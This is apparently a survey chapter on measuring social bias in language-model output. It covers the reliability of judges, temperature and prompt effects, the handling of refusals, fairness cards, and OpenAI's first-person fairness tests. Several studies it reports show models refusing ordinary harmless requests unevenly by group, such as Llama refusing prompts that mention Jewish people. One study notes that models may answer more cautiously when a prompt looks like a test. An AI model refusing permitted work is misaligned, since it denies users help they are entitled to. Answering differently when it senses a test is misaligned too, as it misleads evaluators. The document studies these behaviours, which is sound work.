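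Random variation is easier to deal with. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini gave 94% of responses the same stereotype label on a second run, and most of the labels that changed were for long texts that had scored close to the cut-off. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) recommends combining several runs. It also found a kappa of only 0.51 between different judges, though people rating generated text for subjective qualities typically reach 0.3 to 0.6 with each other.

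Typos and similar noise in a response can also change the judge's verdict. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, took 3,822 responses to questions such as which of two workers lacked stamina, and added typos or slang spellings or removed punctuation. The judge decided whether each response blamed one of the two people or neither. At a realistic level of noise, the most robust judge changed between 0.7% and 1.8% of its verdicts, depending on the type of noise, and the least robust, Llama-3.1-8B, changed between 4.3% and 12.3%. Changes from "neither" to one of the people were far more common than the reverse, up to 120 times as common.

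Ryu and colleagues count any such change as fabricated bias, but they did not check whether the person blamed matched the stereotype. Their result is therefore strong evidence that noise makes some judges find a position where there was none, but weaker evidence that it makes them find stereotypes. The result matters mainly for tests that use informal writing, because language models seldom make typos unless a prompt calls for them.

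Since a scorer is itself a classifier, the tester can hold it to equalized odds. If its true or false positive rates differ between texts about different groups, human labels allow a correction:

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a scorer flags 4% of texts about group A and 6% of texts about group B. Its false positive rate is 2% for A and 4% for B, and its true positive rate is 82% for A and 84% for B. The corrected rate is 0.02/0.80, or 2.5%, for both groups, so the scorer's errors account for all of the apparent bias.

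To estimate these rates, people have to label a random sample of texts from each group, including texts the scorer passed. By the earlier formula, telling a false positive rate of 2% from one of 4% takes about 1,140 harmless texts per group, more than ten times the 100 stories that *From Individuals to Interactions* used to validate its judges.

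## Why results from open-ended generation change with the test

A tester can't check a story about a nurse against an answer key, as they could a multiple-choice answer, because thousands of different stories would be acceptable. A harmful pattern may appear only when someone reads many of them together. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) gives the example of a model that lists only men when a user asks for talented soccer players. Each player may be a good answer, but the list leaves out women. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar harm that builds up across texts. It explains that post-training can make a model's output less varied until it portrays a group in only one way, which is particularly harmful to groups that people have long portrayed one-dimensionally.

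A score for open-ended text is an estimate from a sample of outputs. The tester chooses the decoding settings, the prompts, the number of repeats and how to handle refusals. Any of these choices can change the result, even if the model and the scorer stay the same.

### Length and temperature

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, varied such choices one at a time on GPT-2, a model from 2019. They gave it openings from BOLD, the set of Wikipedia sentence beginnings, and usually sampled 20 completions for each. Their measure of bias was a simple ratio:

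ratio = average score for group 1 / average score for group 2

When GPT-2 added 10 tokens to each opening, texts about women scored 1.07 times as high for toxicity as texts about men. When it added 50, the ratio was 1.43. The ratio for sentiment hardly changed with length, and a tester who measured sentiment would have found little bias at either length. Ratios between religions changed much more: texts about Sikhism scored 18 times as high for toxicity as texts about Hinduism at 10 tokens, and 3.8 times as high at 40. A ratio as large as 18 usually means that the lower score is close to zero, where a tiny change in the score can change the ratio a lot, so the difference between the two scores is worth reporting as well.

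Length probably affected the results partly because Akyürek and colleagues scored the opening and the completion together. When the model added only 10 tokens, much of the scored text was the opening, which came from Wikipedia.

Changing the temperature could even reverse the result. With 10 new tokens, texts about women were more toxic at temperature 1.0, but texts about men were more toxic at 0.6. Always taking the most probable token gave unusually high ratios, but these were based on only one text per opening instead of 20.

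In later experiments, raising the temperature did not consistently increase or reduce bias. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), raising it from 0 to 1 lowered the bias rate of Llama-3.1-8B from about 0.51 to 0.43 but barely affected Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers stereotypes in Nepal, the same change raised average agreement with biased statements from 0.36 to 0.43, while bias in generated text rose and fell irregularly. *FAIRGAMER* (2025), a test of models that play video-game characters, reports that raising the temperature improved the fairness score of DeepSeek-V3.2 by at most about 5%.

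Low temperatures can exaggerate a bias or hide it, depending on whether the same word is more probable for both groups. Suppose a model describes each nurse as either "gentle" or "calm", and picks "gentle" with probability 0.55 for women and 0.45 for men. At temperature 1, the gap is 10 percentage points. If the system always takes the more probable word, it describes every woman as gentle and every man as calm, so the gap is 100 points. If the probabilities are instead 0.40 and 0.10, the gap is 30 points at temperature 1, but always taking the more probable word reduces it to zero because every nurse is described as calm.

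Researchers often set the temperature to 0 to make their results easier to reproduce, but a buyer can learn little from those results about a product that runs at 0.7. It is safest to test with the settings that users will get, including the length limit.

Vladimirova and colleagues saw a change of this kind in a current commercial system. In May 2026 they told a Mistral model that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and the other an assistant, and asked it to guess which was which. In one version, the only clues were that Elena liked birdwatching and Philippe did not like travelling. At temperature 0.2, 50% of the answers made Elena the manager and 26% made Philippe the manager. At 0.7, the shares were 26% and 28%. (The rest were ambiguous.)

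Each share comes from 50 answers, so Philippe's lead at the higher temperature is 14 answers to 13. The researchers call this a flip in the verdict, but it is more accurate to say that Elena's lead disappeared. The model's reasons also changed between responses. In one, it described birdwatching as a hobby that people can pursue locally, which suited the manager, and in another as one that often requires travel, which didn't.

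### The choice of prompts

In a larger experiment, Vladimirova and colleagues varied the prompts but used a single model, the small, open Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Every prompt mentioned a man or a woman who was Christian or Muslim and who worked, or wanted to work, as a CEO, nurse, engineer or teacher. The prompts fell into four families, asking for a description of a job applicant, a story, a bulleted summary of a workplace incident, or an HR memo. Each family had five paraphrases, and the researchers ran every prompt five times at each of two decoding settings, which produced 3,200 outputs.

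The scorer was a list of 12 words, including "submissive", "aggressive", "emotional" and "quiet", and it flagged any text that contained one of them. These are the shares of flagged texts, with 200 texts behind each:

| Group | Job applicant | Story | Workplace incident | HR memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian men | 6.5% | 21% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Muslim men | 1.5% | 23% | 13% | 4% |
| Christian women | 3% | 18.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
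| Muslim women | 0.5% | 13.5% | 6% | 1% |
| Highest rate | 6.5% | 23% | 13% | 4% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 6 points | 9.5 points | 11.5 points | 3.5 points |

An auditor who fails any model whose rate exceeds 5% in any group would fail this model on the job applicants, stories or workplace incidents, but pass it on the HR memos.

The experiment is good evidence that the prompt family matters, but interpreting its figures takes some care. The stories were about 130 words long and the other texts about 100 to 113, so the stories had more chances to include a listed word. Stories are also more likely to use such words innocently. The word "quiet" would count as a stereotype even if it described a street, so the 23% probably overstates how often the model stereotyped Muslim men.

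A model can also fail the 5% rule while treating groups equally, for example if it uses the listed words in 20% of texts about every group. Judged by the gap between groups, the worst family is the workplace incidents rather than the stories.

Chance can also change the verdict, especially near the threshold. The 4% for HR memos represents eight texts out of 200, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 8% even if the texts are independent. The rule also uses the highest of four measured rates, which tends to be an overestimate. If the true rate were 4% in every group, the highest measured rate would average about 5.4%, and the auditor would often fail a model that met the standard. The results for job applicants and HR memos may therefore differ only by chance, but the result for stories is much too high for chance to explain.

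Changing the job in the prompt could reverse which of two groups was flagged more often. With CEOs, the scorer flagged 12% of texts about Muslim men and 3% of those about Christian men. With nurses, it flagged 5.5% of texts about Muslim men and 15% of those about Christian men. The effect of temperature also depended on the type of text. For Muslim men, a higher temperature raised the rate from 17% to 29% in stories but lowered it from 18% to 8% in workplace incidents.

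A story and an HR memo are different tasks, and a model may well stereotype more in one than in the other, so not all of this variation should be treated as noise. A company that sells a story-writing tool should use the result for stories, because the average over the four families, 10.4% for Muslim men, describes none of the tasks. Paraphrases, however, are the same request in different words, so a tester can average over them and use the spread to judge how uncertain the result is.

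Changing a prompt's wording can change the results even when the task stays the same. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, found that the ranking of models by social bias changed with the prompt. According to *DeFrame* (2026), the same stereotype can produce markedly different levels of bias depending on whether the prompt puts it in favourable or unfavourable terms. A tester who uses only one framing may miss a bias that appears under the other.

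Some prompts may also be recognizable as part of a test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models about people with attributes such as long hair or a moustache, and compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". They then made the prompts look more like a bias test, for example by asking for "the gendered pronoun" that came to mind instead of "the word". They measured the change in these probabilities as total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and the average distance was about 0.5 for most of the models.

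The probability mostly moved from "he" to "they", as one would expect if models had learned to be careful in such tests. But asking for a gendered pronoun also changes the question, so part of the shift may not come from recognising a test. Gao and Kreiss say that they do not claim to have found a separate internal state. Their advice that prompts should look like real users' requests is sound under either explanation.

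But wording made no measurable difference to the gap between groups in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring audit, in which models gave ratings and rankings instead of free text.

### Repeating the test

A random seed is the number that starts a system's random sampling of tokens. A new seed gives a new sample of text from the same model, prompts and settings. When Vladimirova and colleagues reran a smaller set of prompts with five seeds, the highest rate of flagged texts in any group ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%, depending on the seed.

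The rerun is presented as evidence that the seed alone can change a verdict near the threshold. That is true in principle, but each seed had only 32 texts per group, so the results ranged only from three flagged texts to four. Both rates are well above the 5% threshold, so this model would have failed with every seed. The rerun mainly shows how coarse a small test is, since a single text moved the rate by three percentage points.

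Repeated runs are still worthwhile. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), six models gave stereotyped answers in some runs but not in others, and a single run would have missed this variation. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues ran two open models with three seeds each, but they could not set a seed for GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's interface. When testers cannot set a seed, they can send the same request several times.

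Repeats can give false confidence, however, because they show only how much the result varies with the same prompts. In the Qwen experiment, changing the seed moved the highest rate by three points, while changing the prompt family moved it by 19. A tester who ran the HR memos with a hundred seeds would measure the rate for memos precisely but would not learn the rate for stories.

### When the model refuses

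Many testers delete refusals, such as "I can't assist with that request", before scoring because they seem to contain nothing to score. But if a model refuses more often for one group than for another, deleting the refusals removes evidence of that difference.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small open models about Americans and North Koreans who had, or had recovered from, a mental health condition. One set of questions asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person, and a second asked what should be done, for example about housing assistance. Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused. In the first set, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 times when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 when the person was American. In the second, it refused 58 of 60 times for North Koreans and 33 of 60 for Americans.

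Even the method of finding refusals affected the result. The researchers searched for phrases such as "I can't", but their original search pattern missed twenty of Llama's refusals about North Koreans because these contained a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Without a correction, the measured refusal rate for North Koreans in the second set would have been 1.15 times the rate for Americans instead of 1.76 times.

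Putting the refusals back and scoring them like any other text may not be enough. Kashif and colleagues tried this with seven scorers: two word lists, the classifier toxic-bert and four language models acting as judges. The table shows the score for North Koreans divided by the score for Americans, using average scores for the word lists and the share of texts flagged as biased for the judges.

| Scorer | First set, without refusals | First set, with refusals | Second set, without refusals | Second set, with refusals |
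|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 (judge) | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral (judge) | 4.96 | 3.78 | no texts flagged | no texts flagged |

With Bias-Lexicon and both of these judges, including the refusals made the models look less biased against North Koreans, the group that Llama had refused more often. The other three scorers were uninformative because toxic-bert flagged none of the refusals and two Gemma judges flagged most texts, refusals or not, which kept their ratios close to 1.

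Only HurtLex's ratios rose, because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t". HurtLex includes "can", so every refusal counted as hurtful. When the researchers removed that entry, the ratios with refusals included fell to 0.77 and 0.97.

### Why a better scorer would not help

Each of these scorers processes one response at a time, so it cannot detect that a model refuses questions about one nationality more often than another. If a model gives the same refusal about an American and a North Korean, a word list gives both refusals the same score. A judge that also receives the question can identify the person it concerns, but it has no access to the model's responses about the other person.

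A little arithmetic shows what happens to the average. Let r be the share of requests about a group that the model refuses, a the average score of its answers, and c the score of a refusal. Then

average for the group = (1 − r) × a + r × c

Suppose the model refuses 70% of requests about group A and 30% of those about group B, and the scorer flags 20% of the answers about each. If the tester deletes the refusals, both groups score 20% and the model looks fair. If the tester keeps them and the scorer counts them as harmless, group A scores 6% and group B 14%, so the model appears to treat group A better. If the scorer flags every refusal, the scores are 76% and 44%. These scores correctly show that the model treats group A worse, but they don't show whether it refused more requests about group A or insulted its members more often.

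The Llama judge came closest to detecting the problem, flagging 17 of the 154 refusals. For 10 of these, its explanation was that the refusal itself denied someone equal service. But it gave the same explanation for refusals that concerned Americans, because it had nothing to compare them with.

As a remedy, Kashif and colleagues propose reporting both the refusal rate for each group and the bias in the answers the model did give. Because the groups are compared after scoring, a simple search for refusal phrases is enough to measure the refusal rate. A judge given both responses to a counterfactual pair could also detect that the model had answered only one of the prompts, although Kashif and colleagues did not test this.

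The second result can still mislead, because refusals change which answers remain. If a model refuses the most provocative questions about North Koreans but answers the same questions about Americans, its remaining answers about North Koreans will tend to be milder. A tester can reduce this problem by comparing answers only when the model answered both questions in a pair, and reporting how many pairs that leaves.

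All the refusals in this experiment came from one model with 8 billion parameters, and the questions were deliberately sensitive, so the refusal rates are weak evidence about everyday use. Llama may also have been reacting to the sanctions on North Korea rather than to the nationality itself. Despite these limits, the argument about scorers holds whenever refusal rates differ.

### What a high refusal rate means

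Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested the same Llama model with different material and found uneven refusals. It refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, its two highest rates. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to a message that said only that the writer loved their people and was proud to be Jewish. Refusals like these prevent people from getting help with ordinary requests about their own community.

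When the request is harmful, a refusal can protect the group. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted each of 41 groups into 800 requests for hostile content, such as a blog post arguing that a group does not deserve education. They gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, which are no longer current. The models refused most often when the target was one of several groups such as Mexican, transgender or Jewish people, and least often when it was American, Canadian, French or Taoist people, or men or women in general. For GPT-4o, the differences by gender were not significant.

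A high refusal rate for Jewish people was a disadvantage in the first experiment and a protection in the second. A tester who pools harmless and harmful prompts can't tell whether a high rate is a disadvantage or a protection. The pooled rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless prompts and 60% of harmful ones, whichever group they mention. If half the prompts about group A are harmful but only a fifth of those about group B are, the model refuses 32.5% of the prompts about A and 16% of those about B, even though it treats the groups identically.

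Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mix:

adjusted refusal rate = (refusal rate on harmless prompts × share of harmless prompts in the whole dataset) + (refusal rate on toxic prompts × share of toxic prompts in the whole dataset)

If 35% of the whole dataset is toxic, both groups in the example have an adjusted rate of 24.25%. In the study's data the correction was small, at most 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model. The adjusted rate still combines two kinds of refusal with opposite meanings, so the separate rates are more informative.

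Some responses are neither clear refusals nor clear answers. A model may write the hostile blog post but add a disclaimer, which Khorramrouz and Levy count as a partial refusal. Separating partial refusals from full ones can change the result. In the first question set of Kashif and colleagues, 28 of 160 answers about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. The models therefore hedged more about Americans, although Llama refused more about North Koreans. Partial refusals are hard to detect automatically. The automatic labels of Khorramrouz and Levy scored 98.4% for full refusals but only 55.9% for partial ones, where 100% is perfect. People should therefore check a sample of the partial refusals before anyone relies on these labels.

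Refusals can also make a model look fair in question-and-answer tests. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tests often count a refusal as a fair answer, even though it may conceal a preference.

### Reporting a result that others can compare

A test of open-ended text should therefore cover each kind of writing the model will do in use. It should include several paraphrases of each prompt, the real product's decoding settings and repeated runs. Testers should report refusal rates by group, separately for harmless and harmful requests. They should also explain how they ran the test, or readers can't tell whether two results differ because of the models or the tests.

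In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues proposed a table for this purpose. Each row gives a set of prompts and its decoding settings. Each column gives a metric and the tool that computed it, and one column is for human ratings of a subsample. Their GPT-3 example shows that the result can depend on the tool. With the BOLD prompts, the classifier Detoxify rated texts about women as more toxic than texts about men at every setting they tried, with women-to-men ratios from 1.60 to 1.83. Perspective API rated the same texts about women as less toxic than those about men, with ratios from 0.83 to 0.85.

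The Fairness Card that Vladimirova and colleagues propose covers more. It is a standard form to accompany a model, a product, or a paper that claims to have improved fairness. It has eight fields, which they illustrate by filling in a card for the Qwen experiment:

| Field | What the tester states | Entry for the Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model and system | Version, type of output, date of the training data, and how the product differs from the underlying model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, March 2026 copy, run locally with a one-line system prompt |
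| Intended use | Who will use it, which uses are high-risk, and which uses the results do not cover | An illustration of sensitivity to prompts, with no claims about hiring, credit or healthcare |
| Harms | Which harms the test covers, and who defined them as harms | Stereotyping and unequal refusal, but not allocational harm |
| Groups | Which attributes and combinations, and how the tester identified them | Gender combined with religion, both stated in the prompt |
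| Test procedure | Prompt families, paraphrases, word swaps, decoding settings, seeds, samples per prompt and treatment of refusals | 320 prompts in four families, two decoding settings, five seeds, refusals kept |
| Metrics and decision rules | Scorers, and the reasons for any threshold | Word lists, with a failure if any group exceeds 5% in any prompt family |
| Mitigations and trade-offs | What the developer did to reduce bias, and what it cost in other respects | No entry |
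| Monitoring | How the developer will check fairness after release and update the card | No entry |

The decision rule on this card resolves the contradiction between the prompt families by covering all four. The model fails under this rule, and an auditor can't change that result by choosing only the HR memos. This works only if the tester sets the families and the rule before seeing the results.

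A card for an academic paper can be shorter, which explains the two empty fields. Vladimirova and colleagues say that a commercial card must also cover mitigations and monitoring, but their example card for an invented chatbot has no section on either. The Qwen card also omits margins of error, which they recommend elsewhere. These omissions are easy to fix, but they show that even the form's designers can leave out something important.

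Companies might complete the card only as a formality, then point to it while carrying on as before. Fairness categories are contested and the definitions can conflict, but a form with numbers in it could make one choice look objective.

Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card standardises what testers disclose and does not impose a definition of fairness. If one team deletes refusals and another counts them, both will record this on their cards, and readers can see where the results diverge. They accept that a company could still choose prompts that make its model look good, and that the card's value depends on outside scrutiny and incentives to use it honestly. They also say that a standard form would be less urgent if large studies found that conclusions stayed the same across prompts, decoding settings and scorers, and that refusals caused no systematic disparities.

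The reply deals well with the charge of false objectivity, but less well with box-ticking. A company could truthfully fill in a card for a test that used only HR memos, and on the figures above, Qwen would pass. Readers would see that the test had only one prompt family, but not that stories would have given a rate of 23%. Someone has to run the missing prompts to find that out. Outsiders can do this for an open model like Qwen, and Vladimirova and colleagues have published their prompts and code. If the provider can change a model without notice, the card may describe a version that outsiders can no longer test.

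## Testing how a chatbot treats its own users

A model that screens CVs for an employer may reject a qualified applicant, while a chatbot that helps people improve their own CVs may give some users worse or more stereotyped help than others. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) call fairness towards the user first-person fairness, and fairness towards people whom a system ranks third-person fairness. Most bias tests, including hiring audits and BBQ, concern people whom the model judges or describes. Eloundou and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and tested its models, suggest that people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's.

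In a single chat, a chatbot may both treat its user unfairly and stereotype someone else. If Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, the reply may be less useful because of Lakisha's name, and it may also describe Emily in a stereotyped way. A tester has to vary Lakisha's name to measure the first effect and Emily's name to measure the second.

### Replaying real messages under other names

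A chatbot can treat its users differently only if it has some information about them. Eloundou and colleagues used the first name as that information. ChatGPT can get it from the user's message, from custom instructions (a profile that the user writes), or from Memory, a feature that stores facts for later chats. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

The researchers took messages that subscribers had sent to ChatGPT between late 2023 and early January 2024, and had OpenAI's models answer each one again with different names for the user. They used only the first message of each chat because later messages depend on the chatbot's earlier replies, and may no longer make sense if a new name changes those replies.

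The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading, which also limited how many private chats people had to see. It sorted about 11.4 million messages by purpose, and 30% of them fit one of 66 common tasks in nine domains, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. The final set had 1.1 million messages. For each message, the researchers randomly chose two women's names and two men's names, which gave four pairs of replies to compare. They also compared Asian, Black and Hispanic names with white names, keeping gender the same within each pair.

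The researchers first had GPT-4o rate the quality of the replies on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and tone, and found no statistically significant difference by gender or race.

### A net score for stereotypes

Two replies can be equally good and still follow a stereotype. When users asked ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, how often it suggested each kind depended on the user's name. The difference between names disappeared when "5" was changed to "some", so a tester who tried only one wording could easily have missed it.

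To find such cases, the researchers gave GPT-4o the message and both replies, but not the names. As the judge, it had to decide whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. In an earlier version, the researchers told the judge which group received which reply, and it called nearly any difference harmful. When they swapped the labels, it often contradicted itself by calling the same pair harmful again. Hiding the groups reduced this problem. The researchers also showed the judge every pair in both orders, because it might favour whichever reply came first.

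A pair that the judge flags may still be an accident, since a chatbot can give different replies to the same message under the same name. Eloundou and colleagues therefore count in both directions. The forward rate is the share of pairs in which the woman and the man received the replies that fit the stereotype. The reverse rate is the share in which they received each other's. The score is the difference:

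net score = forward rate − reverse rate

Suppose a chatbot gives women an education project 70% of the time and men 40% of the time, and otherwise gives an engineering project. The judge flags every pair in which the two differ. The forward rate is 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%, and the reverse rate is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%, so the net score is 30%. If both groups get education half the time, the forward and reverse rates are both 25% and the net score is zero. Without the subtraction, a chatbot that ignores names would appear to stereotype in a quarter of the pairs.

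The net score of 30% is also the gap between 70% and 40%. This holds whenever there are two kinds of reply, because

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q

where p and q are the shares of women and men who get education projects. The net score is therefore a form of group fairness. It compares how often each group gets the stereotyped reply, and the tester doesn't have to list the stereotyped replies in advance.

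The overall score is an average over messages, so opposite biases can cancel out. Two messages with net scores of 30% and −30% would average zero. But Eloundou and colleagues rarely found negative scores, and for GPT-4o mini the reverse rate across tasks was only about a tenth of the forward rate. Cancellation therefore can't have hidden much of what the judge flagged.

### Listing the differences nobody thought to look for

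Some differences are too slight to notice in one pair of replies and may not fit a known stereotype. The Bias Enumeration Algorithm looks for them in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads seven messages at a time, each with a reply to either group, and suggests recurring differences in at most six words each. It repeats this with many random sets of messages.
2. It merges duplicates and turns each difference into a question, such as "Which response uses simpler language?"
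3. It answers every question for every pair of replies, in both orders.
4. The researchers keep the differences that are statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of questions.

GPT-4o can then rate how harmful each remaining difference is. These are some of the differences between replies to women's and men's names for GPT-4o mini, where 50% would mean no difference:

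| Messages | Difference | Share of pairs in which the reply to the woman's name had more of it |
|---|---|---|
| All chats | Simpler language | 52.1% |
| All chats | More concise | 51.3% |
| All chats | More specific examples | 48.7% |
| Requests for a story | Female pronouns for the main character | 52.7% |
| Requests for a story | Slightly darker tone | 48.2% |

Ties count half for each side, so 52.1% means the woman's reply was simpler more often than the man's, by 4.2 percentage points. With 100,000 messages, chance would rarely move the figure by more than about 0.3 points. The difference is real, at least by GPT-4o's ratings, but few users would notice it.

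People don't fully share GPT-4o's standards. When judging which of two replies used simpler language, average human ratings had a correlation of only 0.48 with GPT-4o's. For which used more technical terms, the correlation was 0.67. Given two corrections of the sentence "I are to finish this", GPT-4o was certain that one used simpler language, while people leaned slightly towards the other. Eloundou and colleagues call these results a proof of concept, and expect human ratings to be even closer to 50% than GPT-4o's. The algorithm is probably most useful for generating hypotheses that people can check.

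### What the 2024 study found

Eloundou and colleagues tested six models, all now several generations old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini. On random chats, the net score for harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. By the arithmetic above, a score of 0.1% means roughly 1,000 more women out of a million would get a stereotyped reply than if they had men's names.

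The average hid large differences between tasks. Open-ended requests produced the most stereotypes. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above 2% when users asked for a story, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task.

The researchers could also test versions of four models from before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred responses. Outsiders don't have access to these versions. Biases in the finished models were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller. For example, one user asked "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini's response to "Melissa" described this as a ratio of adults to infants, while its response to "Anthony" related it to chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model gave both the answer 11. This case suggests that some of the improvement may come from correct answers, which leave less room for a stereotype. The researchers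 chose tasks that had shown bias, so the reduction may be different on other tasks. They also acknowledge that other training after the earlier versions may have contributed.

### How far to trust the judge

All these scores depend on how GPT-4o rates harm. To check its ratings, the researchers had people rate pairs of replies to messages from two public collections, again without telling them which group had received which reply. They also tried other language models as judges, and the table compares GPT-4o with the largest, Llama 3.1 405B. "Same direction" is how often the judge's rating and the average human rating leaned the same way.

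| Names compared | GPT-4o: correlation with people | GPT-4o: same direction | Llama: correlation with people | Llama: same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% | 0.82 | 87% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% | 0.77 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% | 0.66 | 46% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% | 0.69 | 58% |

Eloundou and colleagues conclude that judges from other developers did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. This holds for gender, but for Hispanic names Llama's correlation with human ratings was twice as high as GPT-4o's. The study found fewer harmful stereotypes by race than by gender in most domains. At least for Hispanic names, this may be partly because the judge misses stereotypes that people would object to.

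The good result for gender doesn't show how many stereotypes GPT-4o misses. The researchers checked 50 pairs spread across the whole range of its ratings, which is a sensible way to test whether its ratings rise with people's. But nearly all pairs get a rating close to zero, and 50 pairs are too few to show how many stereotypes it misses among them. Suppose people would flag 1% of the pairs that GPT-4o passes, all in the stereotyped direction. The true score would then be more than ten times the reported 0.1%, yet a sample of 50 passed pairs would contain no such case about 60% of the time. To find missed stereotypes, people would need to check thousands of pairs that GPT-4o had passed.

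### From study to release test

OpenAI has turned the method into a shorter test and reports the results in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the user starts by giving a name more common among women or men, such as Ashley or Brian. The model greets them by name, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o still judges the replies.

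The test has just over 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o mini often gave biased replies to them. OpenAI describes the prompts as about ten times harder than ordinary messages, and divides the score by 10 to estimate bias in normal use. GPT-5.5 performed about as well as GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the test shows no clear progress or decline across these models.

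OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes the same test and charts the scores without comment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no section on bias, although it covers jailbreaks, health advice and many other subjects. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but readers of that card can't tell how the model compares with earlier ones on it.

Developers are also hard to compare. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic measured discrimination in Claude 2.0's decisions about people other than the user, so their scores don't correspond to OpenAI's scores for users.

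The OpenAI scores are also difficult to interpret because the prompts were selected for GPT-4o mini's worst cases and can miss those of a newer model. Suppose both models have a net score of 0.5% in ordinary use, but on different messages. GPT-4o mini might score 5% on the hard prompts, which gives the correct 0.5% when divided by 10. The newer model might score only 1%, which would give 0.1%, a fifth of the true figure. A low score from a later model is therefore good evidence that it no longer makes GPT-4o mini's mistakes, but weaker evidence that it doesn't make different ones.

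Six hundred prompts are also few for measuring such small rates. If the judge flags 1.1% of pairs in the forward direction and 0.1% in reverse, the net score is 1%. Using flagged pairs in place of differing decisions, the margin-of-error formula for hiring audits gives about 0.9 points for one pair per prompt, nearly as large as the score itself. Drawing more names and replies for each prompt would help but would not make up for the limited range of prompts. The original study estimated the rate in ordinary use from 20,000 random chats. With a net score of 0.1% and the same ratio of forward to reverse flags, one pair per chat would give a margin of about 0.05 points.

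### Tone, when every user gets an answer

Outside researchers can run simpler tests without access to private chats. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B on requests for career advice. Each of the 30 prompts had eight versions, in which users described themselves as younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. A typical version began "I am a younger male immigrant professional". The rest of the prompt stayed the same, including the requested answer format and length of about 120 to 150 words.

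Neither model refused anyone. The researchers argue that refusals of ordinary requests have become so rare that a test of refusals alone will miss most unequal treatment. They therefore counted polite phrases, negative words and hedges such as "might" and "it depends", and used a standard word-based tool to score sentiment. The hedging score is

hedging = 100 × (number of hedges / number of words)

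so three hedges in a 150-word answer give a score of 2. The difference can matter to someone seeking advice. One user might read "You should take the lead on visible projects", and another that they "might consider, if appropriate" taking on more responsibility.

GPT-4 hedged significantly more with younger men, while Llama's sentiment varied more broadly across the groups. This is some evidence that equal access does not guarantee equal treatment, but the test is small. The researchers collected one answer per model for each combination of prompt and user, or 480 answers in total. They ran the tests in December 2025 and January 2026, but both models date from 2024. Comparing every pair of the eight kinds of user on four measures of tone takes 112 comparisons per model. Five or six of these would pass a 5% threshold by chance, so a repeat of the test would need to correct for the number of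 comparisons.

More hedging doesn't necessarily make advice worse. A confident recommendation to demand a promotion could do more harm than a cautious one. Counting hedging words doesn't show whether the caution was justified, so a tester should also have people, or a judge checked against people, compare the quality of the advice. The fixed format also limits the test. It makes answers easier to compare, but it prevents a model from giving some users longer or more detailed answers, as it might in a normal chat.

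Few users introduce themselves by age, gender and place of birth, so these results may not apply when a chatbot has only the user's name. Tonneau and colleagues found in 2026 that tests based on different demographic cues can lead to inconsistent conclusions. A tester should use the cues that the product receives and, if there are several, report the result for each.

### What a change of name leaves out

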